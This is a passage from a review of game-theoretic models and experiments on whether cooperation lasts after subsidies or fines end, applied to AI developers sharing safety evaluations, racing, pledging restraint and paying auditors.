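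To see which norm prevails, Glass lets strategies with higher payoffs become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting points lead to a population where Cooperation coalition survives and unconditional sharers disappear. The other 20% lead to a population where Chivalry protects unconditional sharers. For this to happen, Chivalry must start ahead of Cooperation coalition by roughly 10 percentage points, plus 0.3 points for each percentage point Cooperation coalition starts with. Both outcomes are fully or almost fully cooperative, and their total welfare differs by 0.3%, so the conflict lowers payoffs but the winner makes very little difference to cooperation or welfare.

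A scheme for shared evaluation could face the same dispute. Some developers might refuse to work with a firm that gives its findings to secretive rivals, while others might regard that firm as the most public-spirited of all and penalise those who shun it. Glass suggests milder penalties for disagreements about enforcement, which he estimates would reduce the losses by more than a factor of ten. Agreeing in advance on how to treat firms that share unconditionally would reduce the losses further.

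His result is also less secure under the replicator equation than under his own selection rule. In the first outcome, Cooperation coalition and two other conditional strategies earn the same. His rule holds each at a third of the population, but under the replicator equation their shares could drift. If Mirror, which treats others as they would treat it, replaced the other two, unconditional sharers would again earn as much as everyone else.

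### Giving access only to contributors

The remaining option is to offer the good only to members. Economists call something a club good if members can share it without using it up and can keep others out. Evaluation findings fit this description well, because developers can keep them secret.

Suppose each evaluation is still worth 0.6 to every developer who sees it, but contributors show their findings only to other contributors. Defectors then earn 0. If a share $x$ of developers contribute, a contributor earns on average

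$$0.6(1+4x) - 1 = 2.4x - 0.4.$$

Contributing is the better choice once more than 16.7% of people contribute. A temporary subsidy that raises the share of contributors above this level can end without fines to replace it. Exclusion works even better with a good that gets used up, such as a catch of fish, because each person kept out leaves more for the others. If contributors divide a pool worth 3 per contribution among themselves, each earns 2, however few they are.

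Someone still has to keep outsiders from getting the findings. If some contributors share theirs with everyone, defection remains unprofitable as long as at least 16.7% of all developers withhold theirs. The threshold is the same for deterring a rare defector with fines, but developers lose nothing by withholding a report, so occasional defectors do not gradually reduce the number who withhold. Drift can still make leaks more common. Members could cut off anyone who leaks, which amounts to Chassang's recursive rule, or pay for access controls, which would require dues again.

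In the simulations in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), players judge each other's reputations before joining a group. Cooperation lasts if every existing member has to agree to admit a newcomer, but not if players can join or stay out as they wish. Refusing to admit a player works as a punishment that does not lower the payoff of the members who impose it.

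Törnberg describes a form of exclusion based on directly measured contributions. In his proposal for a journal of AI-generated research, operators of AI agents earn credits by reviewing others' work and spend them when they submit their own. An evaluation scheme could likewise require developers to test others' models before having their own tested. Törnberg warns that credits may lead to superficial reviews, collusion and barriers to newcomers, and suggests reviewing the reviews, though somebody would have to do that reviewing too.

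The more serious objection in this example is that exclusion partly defeats the purpose of sharing findings. A developer without access to them may release a model with a known flaw, and its users bear the consequences. Members could share urgent warnings with everyone and reserve testing tools, detailed methods and reviews for contributors. Those reserved benefits would then have to be valuable enough on their own to make contributing worthwhile.

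| Mechanism | Condition for enforcement to last | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to leave | Leaving pays more than universal defection and less than cooperation | Cooperation collapses and returns; punishment of contributors can block the return |
| Pool that fines non-payers | The fine for not paying exceeds the dues | Permanent cost; members may prefer a lenient scheme |
| Refusing help to defectors | Net value of mutual help exceeds the net cost of cooperating | Observers must recognise a justified refusal |
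| Advertised punishment | More defectors heed the warning than ignore it | The warning must reach future partners |
| Conformist learning | Most contributors already punish, and visibly | Speeds up the decline when punishers are a minority |
| Coordinated punishment | Enough group members commit before anyone acts | Signatories can leave the fines to others |
| Pragmatic refusal to trade | Enforcers suspend sharing when they are too few | Needs visible principles; sharing still eroded in simulations |
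| Penalties for supporting defectors | Players can read each other's strategies | Rival norms penalise each other |
| Exclusion from the good | Enough contributors withhold access | Leaks; outsiders go without safety findings |

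## Models of AI developers, auditors and regulators with the incentives switched off

No published model appears to combine subsidies for shared safety evaluation with third-party punishment of free riders and then withdraw both. But several models of AI development include rewards, fines or inspections, and setting these to zero shows what behaviour would remain without them.

A simulation in *Data sharing games* (2021) comes closest to an actual withdrawal of incentives. A citizen and an organisation that wants the citizen's data play a prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times and learn from their payoffs. A regulator pays a bonus whenever both cooperate, but only during the first 500 rounds. According to *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), which reports the same experiment, both players keep cooperating after the bonus ends if the regulator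 also runs a tax system. Without the tax, they fail to cooperate even when the bonus is high. The tax continues after round 500, and cooperation might not survive if the regulator withdrew both incentives.

### The race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers must complete $W$ steps to win a prize $B$. Each round brings in revenue $b$, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost $c$ per round and completes one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes $s > 1$ steps, but with probability $p$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Developers copy each other under the Fermi rule.

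Suppose first that the race is short, so the prize matters far more than the revenue. Two safe developers who race each other each earn an average of $B/(2W)$ per round. If we set this amount to 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | $2s(1-p)$ | $s(1-p)$ |

An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half of it, and does so $s$ times as fast. Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/s$. In a population split evenly between the two, the safe developers earn more if $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/(3s)$. In a large population whose members rarely try new strategies, this second condition also determines which strategy prevails most of the time.

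The two boundaries create three regions. When $p$ is low, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe development gives developers the highest joint payoff and also prevails. When $p$ is high, in the compliance zone, safe development gives the highest joint payoff and prevails. The dilemma zone is between the boundaries, where developers would earn more if all were safe but imitation leads most of them to be unsafe. With $s = 1.5$, this zone runs from $p = 0.33$ to $p = 0.78$. These comparisons count only the developers' payoffs, so unsafe development in the innovation zone may still be bad for everyone else.

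To see what a temporary incentive can achieve, let $x$ be the share of safe developers. Without incentives, the payoff gap is

$$f_S - f_U = x - s(1-p)(1+x).$$

At $x = 0$ the gap is always negative, so a population of unsafe developers is stable in all three regions. At $x = 1$ it is positive only if $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2s)$, which is 0.67 here. This third boundary splits the dilemma zone in two. Above it, the game is bistable, and the border between the two basins is at

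$$x^* = \frac{s(1-p)}{1 - s(1-p)}.$$

| Disaster probability ($s = 1.5$) | Best for developers jointly | After the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | All unsafe | Unsafe development takes over |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | All safe | Unsafe development takes over |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | All safe | Safety lasts if a large majority is safe |
| Above 0.78 | All safe | Safety lasts from a starting share below 50% |

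At $p = 0.9$, safety persists if more than 18% of developers are safe when the incentive ends. At $p = 0.7$, the share must exceed 82%. A programme that left 95% of developers safe would succeed at this value, but if unsafe newcomers later replaced 15% of the developers, the share would fall to 81% and safety would collapse. At $p = 0.6$, safety does not persist whatever the starting share.

More competitors make lasting safety less likely. A lone unsafe developer among $N-1$ safe ones wins the whole prize instead of a share of $1/N$, so safe behaviour can persist against it only if $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/(Ns)$. For five developers, this threshold is 0.87. Han and colleagues find that the boundary of the compliance zone rises to 0.94, while the lower boundary of the dilemma zone stays at 0.33. In the short race, these results don't change if a disaster also harms safe rivals, because a safe developer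 who loses to an unsafe one earns almost nothing anyway.

The original model also includes inspections. In each round, an unsafe developer may be found out and earn no revenue for that round. In a short race, the prize is so much larger than the lost revenue that inspections make practically no difference, so ending them changes practically nothing.

In a very long race, revenue matters most and inspections become important. With revenue of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, $s = 1.5$, $p = 0.55$ and a 50% chance of detection, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones whatever their rivals do. Without inspections, an unsafe developer earns 1.08 against a safe rival, while a safe developer earns only 1. Unsafe developers also earn more than safe ones against an unsafe rival, so unsafe development takes over and everyone ends up with 0.9.

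The threat of retaliation can replace these inspections. Some developers in the model, called conditional developers, start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In a long race, an unsafe developer earns only 0.9 against a conditional one, so safety survives if at least 44% of developers are conditional. But while everyone is safe, the share of conditional developers can drift below 44% unnoticed. In a short race, retaliation comes too late to deter unsafe development.

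Han and colleagues probably overstate how easily conditional developers spread in the long race. Their payoffs leave out the disaster risk that these developers face when they switch to unsafe development. Without inspections, conditional developers have the advantage when $p$ is above 0.25, but that threshold rises to 0.5 if they bear the same risk as other unsafe developers.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges among developers

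Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe developers in the short race slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Suppose a sanction slows both developers by an amount $d$, which is smaller than $s$. In a race with many steps, safe developers who punish then have the advantage over unsafe ones if

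$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s - 2d}.$$

This corrects an apparent misprint in the published condition, which multiplies by the number of rounds, although the preceding step requires dividing by it. With $s = 1.5$ and $d = 0.75$, the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.67. If $d$ is at least $s$, neither developer can finish, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

Punishment works here even though punishers slow themselves as much as their rivals. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it gives up little by slowing down. In Han and colleagues' examples, with a prize of 10,000, revenue of 4 and 100 steps, a sanction with $d = 0.75$ lowers the punisher's payoff by about 1% of what a safe developer earns against another safe one. Occasional unsafe entrants would therefore reduce the share of punishers much more slowly than in the public goods game.

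Drift can still undermine safety by reducing the share of punishers. At $p = 0.6$, safe developers can resist a rare unsafe one only if about a third of them are willing to punish. Han and colleagues find a cycle in the dilemma zone, in which unsafe developers replace safe ones who don't punish, punishers replace the unsafe developers, and drift brings back the non-punishers.

Rewards create a stronger temptation to free ride. A safe developer that accepts help without giving any overtakes its helper and wins the whole prize. Rewarders therefore always lose out to other safe developers, although they can help safety return after unsafe development has spread. This is a serious problem for shared evaluation if the findings speed up a rival, because a company that shares them could lose the race.

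Sanctions can also suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, where unsafe development gives developers the highest joint payoff. Rewards don't have this effect. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose voluntary pledges instead. Two developers may agree to be safe, and only those who break the agreement face a sanction, from their partner or from an institution. A developer that signs is safe only if its rival signs too. Simulations with these pledges produce mostly unsafe development in the innovation zone and much more safe development in the dilemma zone.

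The institution never stops imposing sanctions in this model, but the payoffs of the short race show what would happen if it did. Suppose everyone signs and the pledge costs almost nothing. A rival that openly refuses to sign gains no advantage, because signatories are unsafe against it too. It earns $s(1-p)$ instead of 1, so signatories can resist it throughout the dilemma zone without sanctions. A rival that signs and then cheats earns $2s(1-p)$, the same as if there were no pledge, so without sanctions signatories can resist it only if $p$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2s)$.

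Partners could take over the sanctions, but the share willing to punish could drift down while nobody cheats. Withdrawing the incentives would be safer if developers could identify cheats early enough to stop treating them as partners.

### A shared risk with a threshold

Safe developers can also persist without sanctions if they face a common danger that enough of them can prevent. The threshold model by LaCroix and Mohseni contains no rewards or fines, so it describes behaviour after incentives are withdrawn. Each player has an endowment of 1 and can give up a part $c$ of it to follow a safety norm. If fewer than $n^*$ of a group's $N$ members follow the norm, every member risks a loss. Let $\ell$ be the probability of this loss multiplied by its size.

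A player's choice affects the outcome only if exactly $n^*-1$ of the other members cooperate. In a large population with a share $x$ of cooperators, the payoff gap is therefore

$$f_C - f_D = \ell \binom{N-1}{n^*-1} x^{n^*-1}(1-x)^{N-n^*} - c.$$

For groups of five that need three cooperators, with $\ell = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the gap is $3x^2(1-x)^2 - 0.1$, which is positive when between about 24% and 76% of players cooperate. If a subsidy leaves 99% of players cooperating, their share falls to 76% after withdrawal and stays there, and about nine in ten groups still reach the threshold. If the subsidy ends before cooperation has passed 24%, cooperation disappears.

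Nearly universal cooperation can't last here because hardly anyone's contribution is decisive when almost everyone cooperates. Someone who measured only the early decline might conclude that the programme had failed, although most of its effect would last.

LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation does best in small groups. In the same example with groups of twenty and a threshold of ten, one player's contribution decides the outcome at most 18% of the time. The expected benefit of contributing is then at most 0.09, less than the cost of 0.1, so cooperation would not last however many players contributed at the start. They recommend making agreements within small groups such as laboratories or professional organisations, keeping membership voluntary and starting with a few modest commitments. They doubted that UNESCO's planned global recommendation on AI ethics would achieve much more than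 the 84 sets of principles already counted by one survey.

Cooperation in this model depends on the risk that players perceive. If $\ell$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the groups of five, cooperators earn less than defectors at every $x$, and cooperation collapses. Perceived risk could fall like this after years without an accident, even if cooperation prevented the accidents. A funder that withdraws its subsidy may therefore still need to keep developers informed about the danger. Shared evaluations could inform them, but only while somebody continues to carry them out.

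### Paying auditors and regulators

Governments may instead pay outside auditors to test AI systems. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies governments that want to encourage auditing but can't tell high-quality audits from low-quality ones.

Suppose an auditor receives a fee of 1, and a thorough audit costs 0.1 more than a lax one. Developers adapt by being safe when the auditor is thorough and unsafe when it is lax. The government later discovers half of the violations that lax auditors miss. The auditors then earn the following amounts.

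| Payment rule | Thorough auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fee only for catching a violation | −0.1 | 0 |
| Fee unless the auditor missed a violation | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A flat fee rewards lax auditing because thorough and lax auditors receive the same payment, but lax ones do less work. Raising the fee attracts more auditors but doesn't change the lax auditors' advantage. Paying auditors only for the violations they catch doesn't help either, because developers behave well when they know the auditor is thorough, so the auditor finds nothing and earns nothing.

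Bova et al. recommend the third rule, which they call "vigilant" incentives. The government pays auditors unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. In the example, thorough auditors earn more as long as the government discovers more than 10% of the missed violations. The government doesn't have to judge the quality of every audit.

Vigilant incentives stop favouring thorough auditors when developers are safe whoever audits them. A lax auditor then misses nothing and keeps its full fee, so it earns 0.1 more than a thorough one. The share of thorough auditors declines until developers can profit from cutting corners again. Punishers face the same problem when defectors are rare.

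When the government stops paying, a thorough auditor in the example loses 0.1 per audit under all three rules, while a lax one loses nothing. Lax auditing takes over, and developers who adapt to their auditors become unsafe. If customers still trust the audits, they may take fewer precautions than before the scheme began, and safety could fall below its original level. Developers could pay for their own audits, but those who want to cut corners would choose lax auditors, so someone would still have to check for missed violations.

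Governments themselves may lose interest in enforcement. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) therefore includes the government as a player, alongside AI companies and users. In the best outcome, the government regulates, companies generate accurate information and users adopt it. This outcome is stable if three conditions hold:

$$F(1+\alpha) + L_1 + R_1 > C_1, \qquad L_2 + V_1 > C_2, \qquad B_q + D_q + R_2 > C_3.$$

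Here $F$ is the reward that comes with regulation, and $\alpha$ sets the severity of punishment. The other terms on the left are other benefits of good behaviour, and the right-hand sides are its costs. In simulations from several starting points, a large reward combined with heavy punishment leads to the best outcome faster than smaller incentives do.

The incentives appear only in the first condition. If they end, $F(1+\alpha)$ drops out and the best outcome remains stable only if the remaining advantages, $L_1 + R_1$, exceed the cost, $C_1$, and the other two conditions hold. Punishment in this model is a multiple of the reward $F$, so a government that cuts the reward to zero also removes the punishment.

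### Two firms that look ahead

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether two profit-maximising firms could restrain themselves without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), by anticipating how the other will react rather than by imitating it.

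Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster risk per unit of time is $\lambda$. If the risk varies, $\lambda$ stands for the constant risk that would make racing from the safety threshold equally profitable. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's, with $\alpha > \beta$.

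Firms that start level with each other and with safety can avoid any risk of disaster by advancing together at speed $g$, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Whether pacing can last depends on $\lambda$.

| Disaster risk | Result | Example: $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing is an equilibrium; lasting pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two bounds | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
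| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing is an equilibrium; constant racing is not | Above 1 |

Racing together makes profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, so a smaller disaster risk doesn't deter the firms. The upper bound is higher because a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rival.

Between the bounds, both firms are better off if both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of current profit, while racing is worth 0.345. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing from the start.

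A temporary incentive could help the firms move from racing to pacing in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh don't model one, but they show that pacing needs no outside support once both firms expect it to continue. If either firm speeds up, the other races from then on. This threat is credible because racing is the most profitable response to a rival that races. Punishment is therefore in the punishing firm's own interest, so the second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise. Below the lower bound, the firms would return to racing as soon as an incentive ended.

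The threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to firms that develop systems internally and reveal them only after a delay, which lets a firm build a lead before its rival responds. With the same values as before and a constant disaster risk of 0.9, pacing can last if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. At a risk of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09.

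Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from the evaluation organisation METR, could track internal progress and so shorten the delay. Shared evaluation can therefore help firms enforce restraint as well as find flaws. If a foundation paid for the evaluators and later withdrew, the firms' profits from pacing would be unchanged, but the delay might become too long for the threat to work. A funder that wanted to leave would first have to find someone else to pay for the monitoring.

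In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model can't be used to predict whether they would contribute to safety research. If safety is far behind when the game begins, the leading firm may prefer to race forever. The firms also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they cared about the harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

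### Are AI companies an imitating population?

Most models in this section assume many players who copy whatever has worked for others. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and they can work out the consequences of a strategy without waiting for a rival to try it. A company that foresees the collapse of a safety scheme might act to prevent it, or it might start defecting before the subsidy ends.

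The modellers offer only a partial reply. LaCroix and Mohseni model individual researchers in a worldwide community, for whom imitation is a more natural assumption, and describe their results as tentative hypotheses to be combined with experiments and other evidence. In their first paper on the race, Han and colleagues present a baseline for others to extend, and report that its main results hold for different strengths of imitation and for more than two teams. These checks don't show what companies with long-term plans would do.

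There is a better reply from game theory when players decide only once. A state that is stable under the replicator equation is also a Nash equilibrium, so players who calculate their payoffs have no reason to leave it either. If defection always gives the higher payoff, both imitators and calculators end up defecting. When play is repeated, the two kinds of player can reach different outcomes, because calculators consider how others will respond.

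Consider the five developers from the public goods game again. Each earns 2 per round if all contribute, and one that defects alone earns 2.4. Suppose they all agree to stop contributing forever as soon as anyone defects. A defector then gains 0.4 once and loses 2 in every later round. If $\delta$ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, contributing is worthwhile when

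$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} > 2.4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta > \frac{1}{6}.$$

Even rather impatient developers could therefore keep sharing evaluations without subsidies or fines. If it takes $T$ rounds to discover a defector, the condition becomes $\delta^T > 1/6$. With one round per year and $\delta = 0.8$, this holds if discovery takes no more than eight years.

Universal defection is still an equilibrium, since no company gains by being the only contributor. But cooperation among far-sighted companies can also continue after the subsidy ends, if each believes that the others will contribute and will stop if someone defects. A temporary subsidy can therefore have a lasting effect by changing what these companies expect of each other. In the imitation model of the same game, cooperation always declined after withdrawal. Estimates of how long random copying takes to reduce cooperation don't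 apply to far-sighted companies.

However, the threat to end the scheme may not be believable. If one company defects, the other four would still benefit from sharing evaluations among themselves, so they may prefer to continue. A company that foresees this has less to fear from defecting. A threat to share only with contributors would be more believable.

The prospect of a decisive lead also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a company that expects to win the race soon has little to lose from its rivals' later decisions. This happens in the short race, where imitation fails to sustain safety in much of the dilemma zone. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do better when they can respond at once, but their restraint can also break down if the response comes too late. For a few far-sighted companies, the prospects for cooperation after incentives are withdrawn therefore depend less on how many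 of them were cooperating than on how quickly they can detect a defection and whether they can still make the defector worse off for it.

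## Experiments in which people lose the incentive

In the models, what happens after an incentive ends depends on whether players imitate or look ahead. Experimenters can test what people do by giving one group an incentive for a while, removing it, and comparing that group with one that never had it.

The comparison is essential because cooperation usually declines even when the rules stay the same. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which free riding always gave the higher payoff. Participants at first contributed an average of 40% to 60% of what they had, but 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round. Most groups therefore start with some voluntary cooperation. The linear model leaves this out, and an incentive might strengthen or damage it.

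### Losing the power to punish

Fehr and Gächter's experiment had 112 participants. They played in groups of four, with ten rounds in which they could punish each other and ten in which they could not. Each player received 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to the common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor, who therefore lost 0.6. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign points to each other. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings from that round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher one token, but ten points for the same person cost 30.

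Some participants started with punishment and then lost it, while others started without it. Some groups stayed together as partners. In other sessions, the experimenters mixed the participants every round, so people almost always played with strangers. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| | Tenth round with punishment | Tenth round after losing it | Tenth round, punishment not yet introduced |
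|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 12.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Partners | 18.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Cooperation returned to its old level. Over all ten rounds without punishment, partners who had lost it contributed 7.4 tokens on average, compared with 7.6 for partners who had never had it. Among strangers the averages were 3.4 and 4.5, which could be a sign of slight harm to cooperation. But the comparison among strangers is between two sessions and one, and people in the same session influence each other as the groups mix.

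Contributions fell sharply in the first round without punishment. Players evidently foresaw the effect of removing it before they had seen defectors earn more. Among strangers, contributions kept falling for several rounds before levelling off just below two tokens, so experience mattered too. Neither imitation alone nor calculation alone explains both the immediate drop and the later decline.

The experiment differs from a withdrawal of subsidies because the experimenters took away the means of punishing, whereas a foundation that stops paying subsidies leaves members free to punish each other. The rounds with punishment are therefore just as informative, because participants could punish but nobody paid them to do it. Partners contributed more and more over these rounds, and in the last one 82.5% of them contributed everything they had, although by then nobody could gain from disciplining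 a partner. A partner who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which wiped out about two-thirds of that partner's earnings for the round.

Second-order free riding did not undermine enforcement within ten rounds. This is encouraging for a scheme that leaves peer punishment in place, but it is little evidence for or against the models in which punishers disappear slowly over hundreds of units of time.

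### How an incentive can crowd out cooperation

The plain replicator model has fixed payoffs, so it does not predict that cooperation will fall below its original level once an incentive ends. But people's reasons for contributing may change. An incentive crowds out cooperation if it weakens those reasons and crowds it in if it strengthens them.

One possibility is that the incentive changes people's motives. Suppose developers share evaluations voluntarily at a net cost of 0.4 each, but get satisfaction worth 0.5 from doing so. Their net cost including satisfaction, $k$, is then −0.1. A fund begins to fine those who don't share, and developers come to see evaluation as a purely financial matter. Their satisfaction falls to 0.2, which raises $k$ to 0.2. A fine of 0.6 still makes them share, so the programme appears to work. Once the fine ends, sharing leaves each of them 0.2 worse off, so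 they stop, even though they shared voluntarily before the programme began.

A small fine can stop people from contributing even while it is in force. If the fine in this example were 0.1, it would not make up for the lost satisfaction, and developers would stop contributing as soon as the fund introduced it.

Beliefs can have the same effect even if motives don't change. Suppose 60% of players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect at least half of the others to do so, and 40% are egoists, who contribute only under threat of a fine. If everyone knows these shares, 60% contribute without any incentive. Now suppose a fine convinces people that only 40% are conditional cooperators. Everyone contributes while the fine is in place. Once it ends, the conditional cooperators expect too few others to contribute, so they stop contributing too. Contributions fall to zero, which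 gives people no reason to revise their mistaken belief.

In the same example, if the group starts at zero cooperation because everyone expects the others not to cooperate, a temporary incentive that makes people more optimistic about each other can raise cooperation to 60% permanently. Whether an incentive's effect on beliefs helps or harms cooperation depends on what people conclude from the incentive.

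*The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (van der Weele, 2007) uses a model to explain why a sanction might make people trust each other less. The government in the model knows how many egoists there are and the players don't, so introducing a sanction can signal that egoists are common. The government may therefore choose a low sanction to preserve trust. The argument requires the authority to know something about the players that they don't know about each other. A foundation that has only a vague idea of why developers withhold findings would reveal much less by fining them.

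People can also become pessimistic without any such signal. *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Chen, Pillutla and Yao, 2009) argues that people who see others contribute under a reward or fine attribute the contributions to the incentive. If so, developers would learn almost nothing from years of full cooperation about what their rivals will do without the incentive.

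### Trust after a fine or bonus ends

In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) tested whether sanctions weaken the belief that others cooperate for reasons of their own. Participants who had experienced a sanctioning system trusted their fellow group members less than participants who had not. According to Chen, Pillutla and Yao, trust after the sanction ended was lower than in groups that had never had one, but cooperation was not. On average, then, cooperation returned to its old level. However, Mulder and colleagues found that the sanction did undermine cooperation when trust had been high to begin with.

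Chen, Pillutla and Yao suspected that cooperation had held up on average because participants in that experiment received no information about each other's contributions, and so could not see, for example, that some people free rode even under a sanction. In their own first experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in groups of four and learned after every round what each member had contributed. Everyone received 10 points per round, and the experimenters doubled all contributions and divided them equally.

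In some groups, the largest contributor received a bonus of 6 points. In others, anyone who contributed fewer than 5 points was fined 6. A control group had neither. After five rounds the bonus and the fine ended, and all groups played five more.

Both incentives were strong enough to change a selfish player's choice. Players got back half of each point they contributed, so contributing 5 meant a net loss of 2.5 but avoided a fine of 6. Contributing all 10 meant a net loss of 5, which was less than the bonus. The fine gave players no reason to contribute more than 5, so anything above that remained voluntary.

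Chen, Pillutla and Yao predicted that groups that lost an incentive would end up cooperating less than groups that never had one. They report that cooperation fell significantly across their two experiments after the incentive was removed, and they interpret this as evidence that sanctions reduce people's natural tendency to cooperate. The fall alone could also be a return to the earlier level, so the case for harm depends on the comparison with the control group.

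They also tried a moral appeal to cooperate, which raised contributions as much as the sanctions did and had a more lasting effect. How much people trusted the others to cooperate explained the link between the method used and later contributions. An appeal gives people no external reason to cooperate, so when they see others contribute, they can take it as a sign of goodwill. For a foundation, this suggests combining payments with a clear statement of why developers ought to share their findings. However, five rounds among students are weak evidence that an appeal would work for years among competitors.

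Sanctions may also create demand for more sanctions. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005), people who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly whatever they learned about the others' behaviour, and having it made them more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues conclude that installing a sanctioning system can have irreversible consequences. This pessimism makes withdrawal riskier. It might also lead members who fear the end of the fines to pay for enforcement, although supporting a sanction in an experiment is much easier than paying yearly dues for it.

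*Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006) also reports that, in a game with an additional selfish option, a sanction could lead people to choose self-interested behaviour they had not considered before. A developer facing a fine for withholding its findings might similarly learn to publish superficial ones, and could continue after the fine is withdrawn. The harm depended on how much people initially trusted their group and the authority behind the sanction, so withdrawing the same sanction could have different effects in different industries.

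### A day-care fine and payments to farmers

The best-known case of a fine that did lasting harm comes from a field study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four served as controls.

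More parents came late after the fine began, and lateness settled at about twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study, so cooperation was lower than before the fine.

The harm began when the centres introduced the fine and continued after they removed it. This fits the example in which a fine of 0.1 replaces satisfaction worth 0.3. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now regard the extra time as a service with a price, and their guilt did not return when the centres removed the fine.

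Gneezy and Rustichini also consider an explanation in which parents' motives do not change. Parents may not have known at first how a centre would respond to repeated lateness, and some may have feared that it would expel their child. They learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after the fine ended. If this explanation is correct, the size of the penalty matters for funders, because a large fine would not have reassured parents and might have left them thinking that the centre took lateness seriously.

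In Colombia, by contrast, changes in land use largely persisted after payments to farmers ended. Stefano Pagiola, Jordi Honey-Rosés and Jaume Freire-González (2016) studied a programme in Quindío that paid farmers between 2003 and 2008 for environmentally beneficial practices such as growing trees in their pastures. They surveyed participants and a control group in 2011.

Part of the reason is probably that trees in a pasture provide shade and fodder once they are established. Establishing them takes money and effort, but the payment covered this start-up cost, and the practice could then pay for itself. This explanation does not require any change in the farmers' attitudes. A payment for leaving a forest uncut would be different, because once it ends, clearing the land is as profitable as before. The plain model then predicts that clearing resumes, although the programme has delayed the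 loss of forest.

Shared evaluation might have a similar start-up cost. Suppose an evaluation costs a developer 1, and half of that goes into building test environments it can reuse. Once they exist, an evaluation costs 0.5 and is worth 0.6 to the developer. The net cost has fallen from 0.4 to −0.1, so the developer would keep testing without a subsidy. It might still need a separate incentive to share the results if they help a rival.

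### Habits carried over from one game to another

An incentive might also make people more cooperative by giving them practice at cooperating. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) placed participants in one of two environments and then observed them in games that offered no incentive to cooperate. The incentive in the first stage was the prospect of meeting the same partner again, not a subsidy or fine.

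In both environments, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 4 to each player and mutual defection paid 1. In the cooperative environment, defecting against a cooperator paid 5, and the pair continued after each round with probability 7/8. A player who defected gained 1 immediately but could lose 3 in each of an expected seven further rounds. In the uncooperative environment, defecting against a cooperator paid 6, and the probability of another round was 1/8. A player who defected gained 2 immediately and could lose an expected total of about 0.43 in later rounds.

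In the first experiment, 96 people played about 50 rounds and then a series of one-off games with other anonymous participants. In one of these, the dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide 100 units with another. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7%, compared with 9.5% for people from the uncooperative one. The recipient makes no choice, so expectations about the recipient's choices cannot explain the difference.

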